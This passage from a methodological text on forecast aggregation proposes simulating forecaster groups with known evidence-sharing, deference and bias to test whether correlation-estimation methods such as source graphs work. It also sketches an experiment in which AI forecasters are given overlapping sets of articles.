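A simulation does not need resolved questions, because the analyst decides what the forecasters share. It could start with the earlier case of ten forecasters who share six of their ten pieces of evidence, which gives a true error correlation of 0.6. The analyst would then create other groups with the same correlation but a different cause, such as shared ignorance, shared bias or deference. A source graph should give 0.6 for the first group and about zero for a group that shares only ignorance. If a combined method gives 0.6 for both, it is probably relying on its starting assumption.

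*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) provides a way to simulate deference. Each expert makes a forecast, sees the original forecasts of certain others, and then reports a revised one. Suppose experts A and C each see only B's forecast, while B sees both of theirs. If the original errors are independent and equally large, each expert should report the average of their own forecast and those they saw. The errors in A's and B's reports then have a correlation of 0.82, and those in A's and C's reports have a correlation of 0.5. A source graph that recorded only direct contact would miss the correlation between A and C, because neither saw the other's forecast.

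The analyst could simulate thousands of such groups and count how often the 90% ranges contain the true correlation. If only 70% do, the ranges are too narrow. The simulated forecasters should also make human mistakes, such as forgetting 40% of their sources or overestimating how far others agree with them. Otherwise the simulation would make questionnaires and meta-predictions look more reliable than they are.

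Simulated people follow rules the analyst writes, so a method that works on them could fail with real people. An experiment with AI forecasters would be somewhat more realistic. Researchers could give each system ten articles about a question, vary how many articles each pair of systems shares, and collect forecasts, reasons and meta-predictions. They would need hundreds of questions that resolve soon. They would also need some pairs with no shared articles as a baseline, because Aitchison and colleagues found that many leading models make similar forecasts anyway. The rise in error correlation above that baseline would measure the effect of the shared articles, and researchers could check whether each proxy rose by the same amount.
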